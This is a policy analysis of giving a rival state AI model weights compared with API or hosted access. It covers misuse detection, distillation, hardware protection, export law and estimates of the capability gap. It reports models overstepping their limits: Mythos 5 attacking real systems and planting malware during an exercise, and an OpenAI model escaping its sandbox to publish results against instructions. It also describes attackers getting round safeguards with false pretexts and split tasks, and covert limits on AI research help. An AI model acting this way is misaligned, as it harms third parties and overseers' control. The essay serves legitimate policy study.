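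Filtering and retirement can work together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in a country the company doesn't serve who spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to two of the weakest models. When Anthropic retired one of them, the researcher had to move to the other. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the researcher only limited help, much of it clerical.

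### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Its investigators found that a group was using the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

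The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It scanned networks, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

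This deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared intelligence with the authorities. It later used what it had learned to improve its classifiers.

If the group had run the model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no records to examine and no accounts to close. Some victims might still have noticed intruders in their networks. But the attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect an AI model was doing the work, or that the same people were attacking 29 other organisations. Only the attackers would have had the full list of targets and their instructions to Claude. Even in the real case, Anthropic could see only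 the group's use of Claude, not its use of other models or what it did after the bans.

### Military and surveillance use

A developer that runs its model sometimes finds out that a rival is using it to develop weapons. In a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, a user in China with links to military research institutions built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software ranked targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them over campaigns lasting several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and a command bunker.

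Anthropic could follow this project through 12 versions of the software, whereas governments and United Nations investigators have usually had to piece together such projects from recovered weapons and public documents.

The company also found a Chinese municipal cyber police unit using Claude to track public opinion and query a government surveillance database. A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A government that learned of such a request could warn the organisers.

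A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted the design work. But the ban had no effect on the platform itself, which used AI models on local machines that Anthropic could not monitor. A state that received frontier weights would be just as independent of the developer, with a much stronger model. If the transfer agreement prohibited military use, the leader would need spies or inspectors to find out whether the recipient was complying.

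### Defects that the leader discovers too late

The leader might also learn after the transfer that the model behaves dangerously. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June 2026. On 30 July, the company disclosed that the model had attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the main public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

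Anthropic at first treated this mainly as an operational failure, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing its task and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When investigators reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testing before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

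In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems, but it found that its new live monitors reliably caught and blocked such actions. A state that had received Mythos 5 in June would have the model that took these actions more often, without the monitors to block them.

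The leader could warn the recipient and send corrected weights. But the recipient would have to trust that its rival had not hidden anything in them, and would need to repeat any fine-tuning it had done on the old ones. The safer model might also be more capable, as successors usually are, so sending it could further reduce the leader's advantage. If the leader refused to send it, the recipient's armed forces might keep using a reckless model.

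OpenAI found similar problems in a model that can work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had told the model to post some results only to the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access. It restored limited access only after building new tests from this and other failures, retraining the model and adding a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions.

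Developers also look for model flaws in ordinary conversations with users. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find chats in which the user became more frustrated or upset. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. After a transfer, the developer could still use its own users' conversations to find flaws common to both copies. It would miss flaws that appeared only in the recipient's work or that the recipient had introduced by retraining the model.

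### Onward spread

The recipient might pass the weights to an ally or lose them to a thief. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are no more secure than the less careful holder keeps them.

Suppose that the leader has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in any year, that the recipient has a 10% chance, and that the two risks are independent. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90)^5, or about 47%, compared with about 10% if the leader had kept the only copy. Even if the leader made its own copy impossible to steal after the transfer, the recipient's copy would leave a 41% chance. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the leader gets much less benefit from spending on its own security after a transfer to a less secure holder.

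The recipient has good reason to protect an exclusive advantage, but it may need to distribute copies to get full use of the model. Anthropic thought the users in two of the Chinese surveillance cases were probably state contractors, with low confidence in one case and medium confidence in the other. If contractors received copies of the leader's model, the weights would be only as safe as the worst-protected contractor's computers. The leader could offer help with security, but a government is unlikely to let a rival inspect the defences around its most sensitive systems.

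If someone published the stolen weights, others would probably soon release versions without safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. The leader would then face misuse by criminals and third countries as well as by the recipient.

### What monitoring misses

The oversight the leader gives up is far from complete. The 2025 espionage group got into several organisations despite Anthropic's safeguards. In the later surveillance cases, Anthropic admits that its protections "did not perform uniformly". Claude refused one request from a user linked to the Chinese police, but when the user rephrased it, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for control. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, although the safeguards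 blocked many of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Bans can also be short-lived. Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. The platform hid its users' requests by routing them through a service that kept no data, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The published cases include only the misuse Anthropic discovered, so they don't show how much it missed.

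Imperfect oversight still has some value. The bird flu researcher had to work with weak models, and the espionage group lost the accounts Anthropic found. A recipient with its own copy of the weights would face neither obstacle.

A state that knows a foreign company is watching may take its secret work elsewhere. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying he has seen users switch to open models when the company's safeguards caused them too much trouble. The user who planned attacks on Taiwan was already running a second model on an internal network.

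Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards uses that nobody monitors. Gomes is mainly concerned with poorer countries that can't train frontier models, and much of the evidence comes from chip smuggling and from employees using forbidden chatbots.

A rival with strong models of its own, such as China, could more easily move its military work off the leader's service. The leader would then learn nothing about that work by monitoring the service, but the rival's military would have to do without the leader's best model. Transferring the weights would give the military that model, and the leader's monitoring would still reveal nothing about the work.

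Gomes proposes building supervision into the chips, which could record training runs and limit unverified ones. This might preserve some oversight of a model running abroad, but only if the recipient accepted such chips and kept the weights on them. China could avoid the restriction by using its own, weaker chips.

### Outside scrutiny

Supporters of open weights, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, argue that wider access improves scrutiny and defence. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper add in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can check whether an open model meets agreed standards, so rival states don't have to rely on each other's claims.

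A transfer to one government would bring only some of these benefits. The recipient could use the model to repair its software, which would also help the leader wherever both countries use the same programs. The recipient's researchers might find a flaw in the model that the leader missed. But if the flaw also allowed attacks on the leader's copy, the recipient would have a reason to keep it secret.

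A developer can also invite scrutiny without giving up the weights. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Mythos 5 attack and similar incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees.

### The recipient's own rules

The recipient would have its own reasons to supervise the model. China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to keep generated content in line with "core socialist values", and to act against users who break the law and report them. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected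 behaviour.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to an army or a security ministry that ran the leader's model only for its own staff. Either might have strict internal rules, but the leader would have no reliable way to know what they were or whether anyone followed them.

Chinese officials pay some attention to the risks that worry a leading state. Loke and Casper report in The Wire China that in 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. American media reported that unexpected AI behaviour and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups were on the agenda for the Beijing summit in May 2026. Neither the Chinese nor the American government wants a model to help a terrorist with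 a biological weapon or to attack its operators' own networks.

The developer and the rival state have conflicting interests over how the state itself uses AI. Anthropic bans accounts that use its models to profile dissidents or develop weapons, but the Chinese government assigns such work to its own agencies. A Chinese regulator could supervise the model conscientiously and still have no reason to stop those agencies from using it this way.

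## How much do API access and hosted deployment give away?

A leader that keeps its weights can still lose part of its lead through API access, because a rival can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. This probably narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hosted deployment carries the same risk, and if the servers are in the rival's country, the rival may also be able to extract the weights. But a leader can end API access or hosted deployment far more easily than it can undo a transfer of weights, as the US government showed in June 2026.

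### What the answers are worth

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. o1 had to answer each question only once, and the researchers could reuse the examples to train any number of models.

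Chinese companies seem to do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million of these between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. The counts are Anthropic's own, cover different periods, and describe the actions of its competitors.

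Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what it thinks is enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. That is very little compared with the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training, so Claude's answers mainly help with the later stages. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a laboratory gains most in areas where it has not yet built its own training pipeline. Much other distillation is routine, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data.

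### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but object to companies using it to copy restricted abilities in breach of the developers' terms.

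According to the advisory, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and makes development significantly faster and frontier models cheaper to train. Its summary doesn't quantify either saving. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These inconsistencies don't refute the main accusation, which matches Anthropic's earlier report, but they are a reason to be careful with the stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

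The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out on 16 July. If the agencies are right, a rival can quickly use a new model's answers, though probably only in the last stages of training.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. It said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report also includes a complaint about the broad regional limits in some American companies'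 user agreements. At the foreign ministry's press conference of 9 September 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and accused the United States of smearing China.

The commerce ministry had made a similar argument in July, when American officials first accused Moonshot over K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while defending the practice as widespread in both countries. The ministry disputed who had done it and whether it was wrong, but not whether distillation works.

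### How close distillation brings a rival

In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Dario Amodei estimates that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but cannot make them equal or better. He gives no calculation, and his company has a commercial interest in restricting distillation. But the estimate fits Epoch AI's view that distillation helps a laggard catch up but not overtake.

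A rival can't distil the leader's model until that model exists, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. Epoch AI's essay adds that a model needs large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the rival still has to build its own practice environments. Leaders can also restrict their strongest models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

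A distilled model may also seem closer to its teacher in ability than it is. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune such models to particular benchmarks, leaving them weaker elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related point in April, saying that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

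The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, but SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. SCSP's report uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

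Tighter defences at American companies may have helped delay a Chinese model. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The source is anonymous, and large models are often late for other reasons. But if the account is right, distillation helped Z.AI considerably, and American companies could make it harder without closing their APIs.

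### What a leader can still control through an API

The advisory recommends that developers look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A developer can also limit help with particular subjects. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for building frontier models, including work on training pipelines and chip design, in ways users would not see (Willison (2026) quotes the policy). Researchers objected that the company could be sabotaging their work without telling them. Willison reported on 11 June that Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

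Neither measure recovers what a rival has already taken. After the leader closes the API, the rival can keep training on the answers it has saved, and Anthropic points out that the resulting models lack the original model's safeguards. The leader can therefore cut off only future access, and each month of access may leave the rival with some lasting gain.

An agreement between states could make distillation harder to spot. If the leader gave a million of the rival's officials access to a model, and each received 10,000 tokens of answers a day, together they would receive 10 billion tokens a day. In ten days they would have as many as MiniMax may have collected from Claude. This comparison overstates the danger, because routine answers about pension rules are much poorer training material than answers to well-chosen questions. But a cap low enough to rule out distillation would also rule out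 ordinary government use, so the leader would have to inspect the requests, and the rival would probably object.

### Hosting a copy on the leader's soil

A hosted deployment on the leader's soil gives away little more than an API does. The recipient may get guaranteed access to chips and stricter rules about who can read its requests, but the leader's staff still guard the building and can switch the machines off.

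The leader can also make it hard to send the weights out over the network by limiting the speed of the outgoing connection, since text needs very little bandwidth. Suppose 1,000 copies of the model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. They need an outgoing connection of only 200 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a file the size of K3 would take 90 days to send, even if the thief used the whole connection and users got no answers. The limit does not stop someone who can enter the building and carry out a drive.

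Privacy is harder to negotiate. A government will not want a rival's engineers to read its officials' requests, but the leader needs some access to them to detect distillation or attacks. The two could agree that only an automated filter scans the requests and that it reports only certain kinds of misuse. But the filter would run on the leader's machines, so the recipient would have to trust the leader's description of it.

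### Hosting a copy on the rival's soil

The recipient may want the machines on its own territory so that its data stays in the country and nobody can cut off its access by severing a cable. Speed is a weaker reason, because a signal takes only about a tenth of a second to cross the Pacific and back by optical fibre, while a model takes many seconds to write a long answer.

The leader must then protect weights on machines in a building its rival can enter. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a drive or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls the computer could then copy them from memory.

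Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to hide data, including model weights, from whoever runs the machine. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip. It encrypts data on its way to a protected area of memory and decrypts it only when the data returns to the chip. The machine's administrator, and even its operating system, should see only scrambled data. Some AI chips offer a version of this, so a model can run across processors and AI chips without exposing its weights to the rest of the machine.

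The leader also has to know that it is sending the weights to a genuine chip running the right software. It can find out through a procedure called attestation:

1. The leader sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key at home.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a checksum of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The leader's server checks the signature and compares the checksum with that of the approved software.
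4. If both are correct, the server sends the key through an encrypted channel that only the protected part of the machine can read.

If the recipient changed the software to save a copy of the weights, the checksum would change and the leader would withhold the key. The approved software could also request permission from the leader every few hours and erase the decrypted weights if it received none, leaving only encrypted files that the rival had no key to open. In principle, the leader could then end the deployment from abroad even after the rival had seized the building.

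All this depends on secrets inside hardware that the rival can reach. Academic researchers with physical access have defeated such protection on commercial server chips. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, because they designed the technology mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and want protection from its software and staff. A state has more money, more time and better laboratories than a university group. It would need to succeed only once, and it could practise on identical machines bought elsewhere.

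The leader can add tamper sensors, cameras and its own guards, much as Britain planned to supervise its Avon engines abroad. These would make an attack slower and easier to notice, but the host government can expel the guards. A careful attack might also leave the deployment running normally, so the leader would still believe it could switch off the rival's only copy. For now, a leader should host a model on a rival's soil only if it could accept the rival getting the weights.

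### Letting the leader's engineers run the model

A leader could offer a model's help without letting the rival use the model. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, proposes this for Mythos. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could let an agreed group of systemically important Chinese firms have their code tested for security flaws. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests under a token cap. Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions.

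This would give away very little. The firms would receive a list of flaws to repair, which is poor material for distillation, and they could not ask Mythos to attack anyone. The cap would limit any further benefit. Repairing a large bank's software might also benefit the leader, since a financial crisis in China would spread beyond China.

The difficulty is for the Chinese firms, which would have to show their code to American engineers. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to take part in a US government clearing house for software vulnerabilities and to give officials early access to its misuse reports. A Chinese bank could reasonably fear that American intelligence would learn of a flaw before the bank had fixed it. The essay says that major Chinese platforms are unusually exposed because their designers had to accommodate state surveillance. Beijing might prefer to wait for a Chinese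 model that could do the same work. According to the essay, Anthropic's founder expected one within six to twelve months.

### The suspension of June 2026

That summer, the US government inadvertently tested whether access to a hosted model can be revoked. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while only a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

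At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order to suspend both models for foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, but Anthropic understood it to be about the weakness that Amazon's researchers had reported.

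The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, even though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic complied but said publicly that the order was a mistake. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

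The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its strongest new models for testing, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

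The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw an API-only model within hours, even when the developer objects and the model has a huge number of users. The government was also able to reverse its decision when it changed its mind.

The withdrawal was very imprecise, though. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that officials who favoured selling advanced chips to China also wanted to ban Britain from using America's best models. A leader that served a rival through dedicated accounts could close them without cutting off anyone else, but it would need to have set up that separation in advance.

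The shutdown also could not take back answers that users had already received. If the September advisory is right about K3, Moonshot had enough of Fable 5's answers by mid-July for them to be useful, despite the suspension. The company that received the order was on American soil and obeyed American law. For a deployment on a rival's soil, the leader would have to rely on the hardware to enforce such an order. The government acted over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, which gives any recipient a reason to doubt that its own access would last.

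### How American export law treats weights and access

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless those weights were published. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send such weights privately to Beijing, but not to publish them. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The administration also stopped enforcing the rule.

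The law had long treated remote access more leniently than transfer. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 which held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, a developer could need a licence to send a rival the weights but would not need one to answer its queries.

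The June letter departed from this by treating API access as something the department could license. It relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence had a factual basis, but says applying the regulation to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. A bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order, but that did not settle whether it had been lawful.

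The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers the chips and not the models that run on them, but a large hosted deployment for a Chinese company might need a licence, depending on where the machines were and how many the company used.

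These rules would not stop a government that wanted to share a model with a rival, because it could issue the necessary licences itself. They matter more for withdrawing access later, because they let the government legally order a company to stop providing it. The table compares the three forms of access on the points that matter most to the leader's safety.

| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
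|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Stays in the model, though users may find prompts that get around it | Stays in the model unless the recipient extracts the weights | The recipient can remove it cheaply |
| Extension | The recipient can build tools around the model and distil its answers, but can retrain it only if the provider offers that service | As with an API, on a copy reserved for the recipient | The recipient can retrain, merge and distil the model as far as its chips and skills allow |
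| Insight | Only what the answers reveal | As with an API, unless the recipient breaks the hardware protection | Almost all of the design and some later-stage training data, but few of the training methods |
| Oversight | The provider can read and filter requests | The provider can do as much as the agreement allows | The provider sees nothing without inspectors or spies |
| Recall | Within hours, but the recipient keeps what it has distilled | Within hours on the leader's soil; on the rival's soil, only if the hardware protection holds | Impossible to enforce or verify |

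## How much of the leader's safety margin does a transfer use up?

If a leader hands over the weights of its best model, its lead in models falls to zero that day, and so does its safety margin. The leader can rebuild both by developing better models, but it would have to wait months before it could slow down for safety work without the recipient catching up. The length of the wait depends mainly on how far ahead the leader was in know-how and how much the model speeds up the recipient's own research.

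### How far ahead is the United States?

Evaluators usually measure the lead by testing the best Chinese model, finding an American model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two release dates. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it has an even chance when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then rescaled ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time.

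The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on one set of contest mathematics problems they scored 97% and 100%. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. Eight months is a more credible estimate, because CAISI included tests that aren't public, which a developer can't easily train for, and committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

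By the summer the gap had narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The result on the long task may be more relevant to AI research,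 which also takes sustained work, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Using its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This four-month gap is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the countries, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both open and Chinese. It would overstate the American lead if Chinese companies were keeping better models to themselves.

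Other estimates are harder to check. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said in June that the lead was only six to nine months, but it gives no method for his figure. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap was about three to six months, and thought it could widen to nine if American companies completely blocked distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes this estimate from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

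The evaluators compared models that companies have released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models they keep private. American companies hold some models back too, and a leader that handed over an unreleased one would give up more of its lead than these estimates indicate.

### What Kimi K3 changed

After Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, some commentators concluded that the American lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that US officials had been taking comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also thought K3 had overturned the conventional view of the gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That article's headline put the new gap at a couple of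 weeks.

The test results are much more mixed. The Decoder reports that K3 came first in a ranking of models by how much people liked the web pages they built, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90%.

K3 was also well behind at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's software for running web programs, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The assessment is preliminary and doesn't convert these differences into months. K3 did complete the whole network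 attack in one of ten attempts, so it can already break into small, weakly defended networks without human help once it has initial access.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the Americans overall, with a median guess of six. He thought Moonshot was closer to them in the later stages of training than in the first, which fits with distillation helping mainly later on. He also suspected that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

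Benchmarks alone give a smaller gap. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to eight points on its index, or two points a month. Fable 5 was five points ahead of K3, which at that rate is about two and a half months. The true figure for July 2026 is probably between that and thezvi's six months. K3 showed that a Chinese company could match America's best models at some commercially valuable work within weeks of their release, but America still had a lead.

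thezvi adds that the months are now "denser", meaning that each contains more progress than before. A lead can therefore shrink in months and still represent a large difference in ability.

### Could the lead grow to a year or two?

Anthropic's essay *2028*, published in May 2026, put the American lead at "at least several months". It argued that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad and preventing distillation. The essay doesn't explain how Anthropic derived that range, and the company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition.

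In November 2026, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If Chinese progress as a whole slowed by half, an eight-month lead would grow by half a month every month, reaching 12 months in summer 2027 and 24 months in summer 2029. By this rough estimate, the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible by 2028, but the upper end would require an even sharper slowdown. Moonshot may also be unusually exposed, since Parekh reports that the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips was through data centres outside China.

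### A simple model of the gap

This model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let K be the gap in know-how, measured as the number of months the recipient's developers would need to match the leader's current best model by their own methods. Suppose K is eight months, which is CAISI's April estimate and close to the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers feared they would be behind without distillation. Suppose also that both countries' developers progress at the same pace, and that the recipient uses the leader's model but doesn't improve it.

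If the leader is eight months ahead when it transfers its best model, the gap between the two countries' best models falls to zero that day. Three months later, the gap is three months, because the leader has improved its model while the recipient's developers are still five months from matching the transferred one. They match it after eight months, and from then on the recipient's best models are its own, eight months behind the leader's. In general, t months after the transfer, the gap is the smaller of t and K, the leader's original lead in months.

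Over the first eight months, the gap averages four months instead of eight. After that, the gap returns to eight months and the transfer has no further effect.

The larger the leader's advantage in know-how, the more months of lead a transfer uses up. With a know-how gap of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range, the leader would lose an average of nine months of lead and take 18 months to recover. With a gap of four months, it would lose an average of two months and recover in four. If K3 reflects improvements in China's own methods, a transfer to China would now set the leader back less than it would have a year earlier. If K3 mostly reflects distillation, the know-how gap may still be close to eight months.

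Export controls would make a transferred model useful to the recipient for longer. If a chip shortage halved the recipient's pace, its developers would need 16 months instead of eight to match the model they received.

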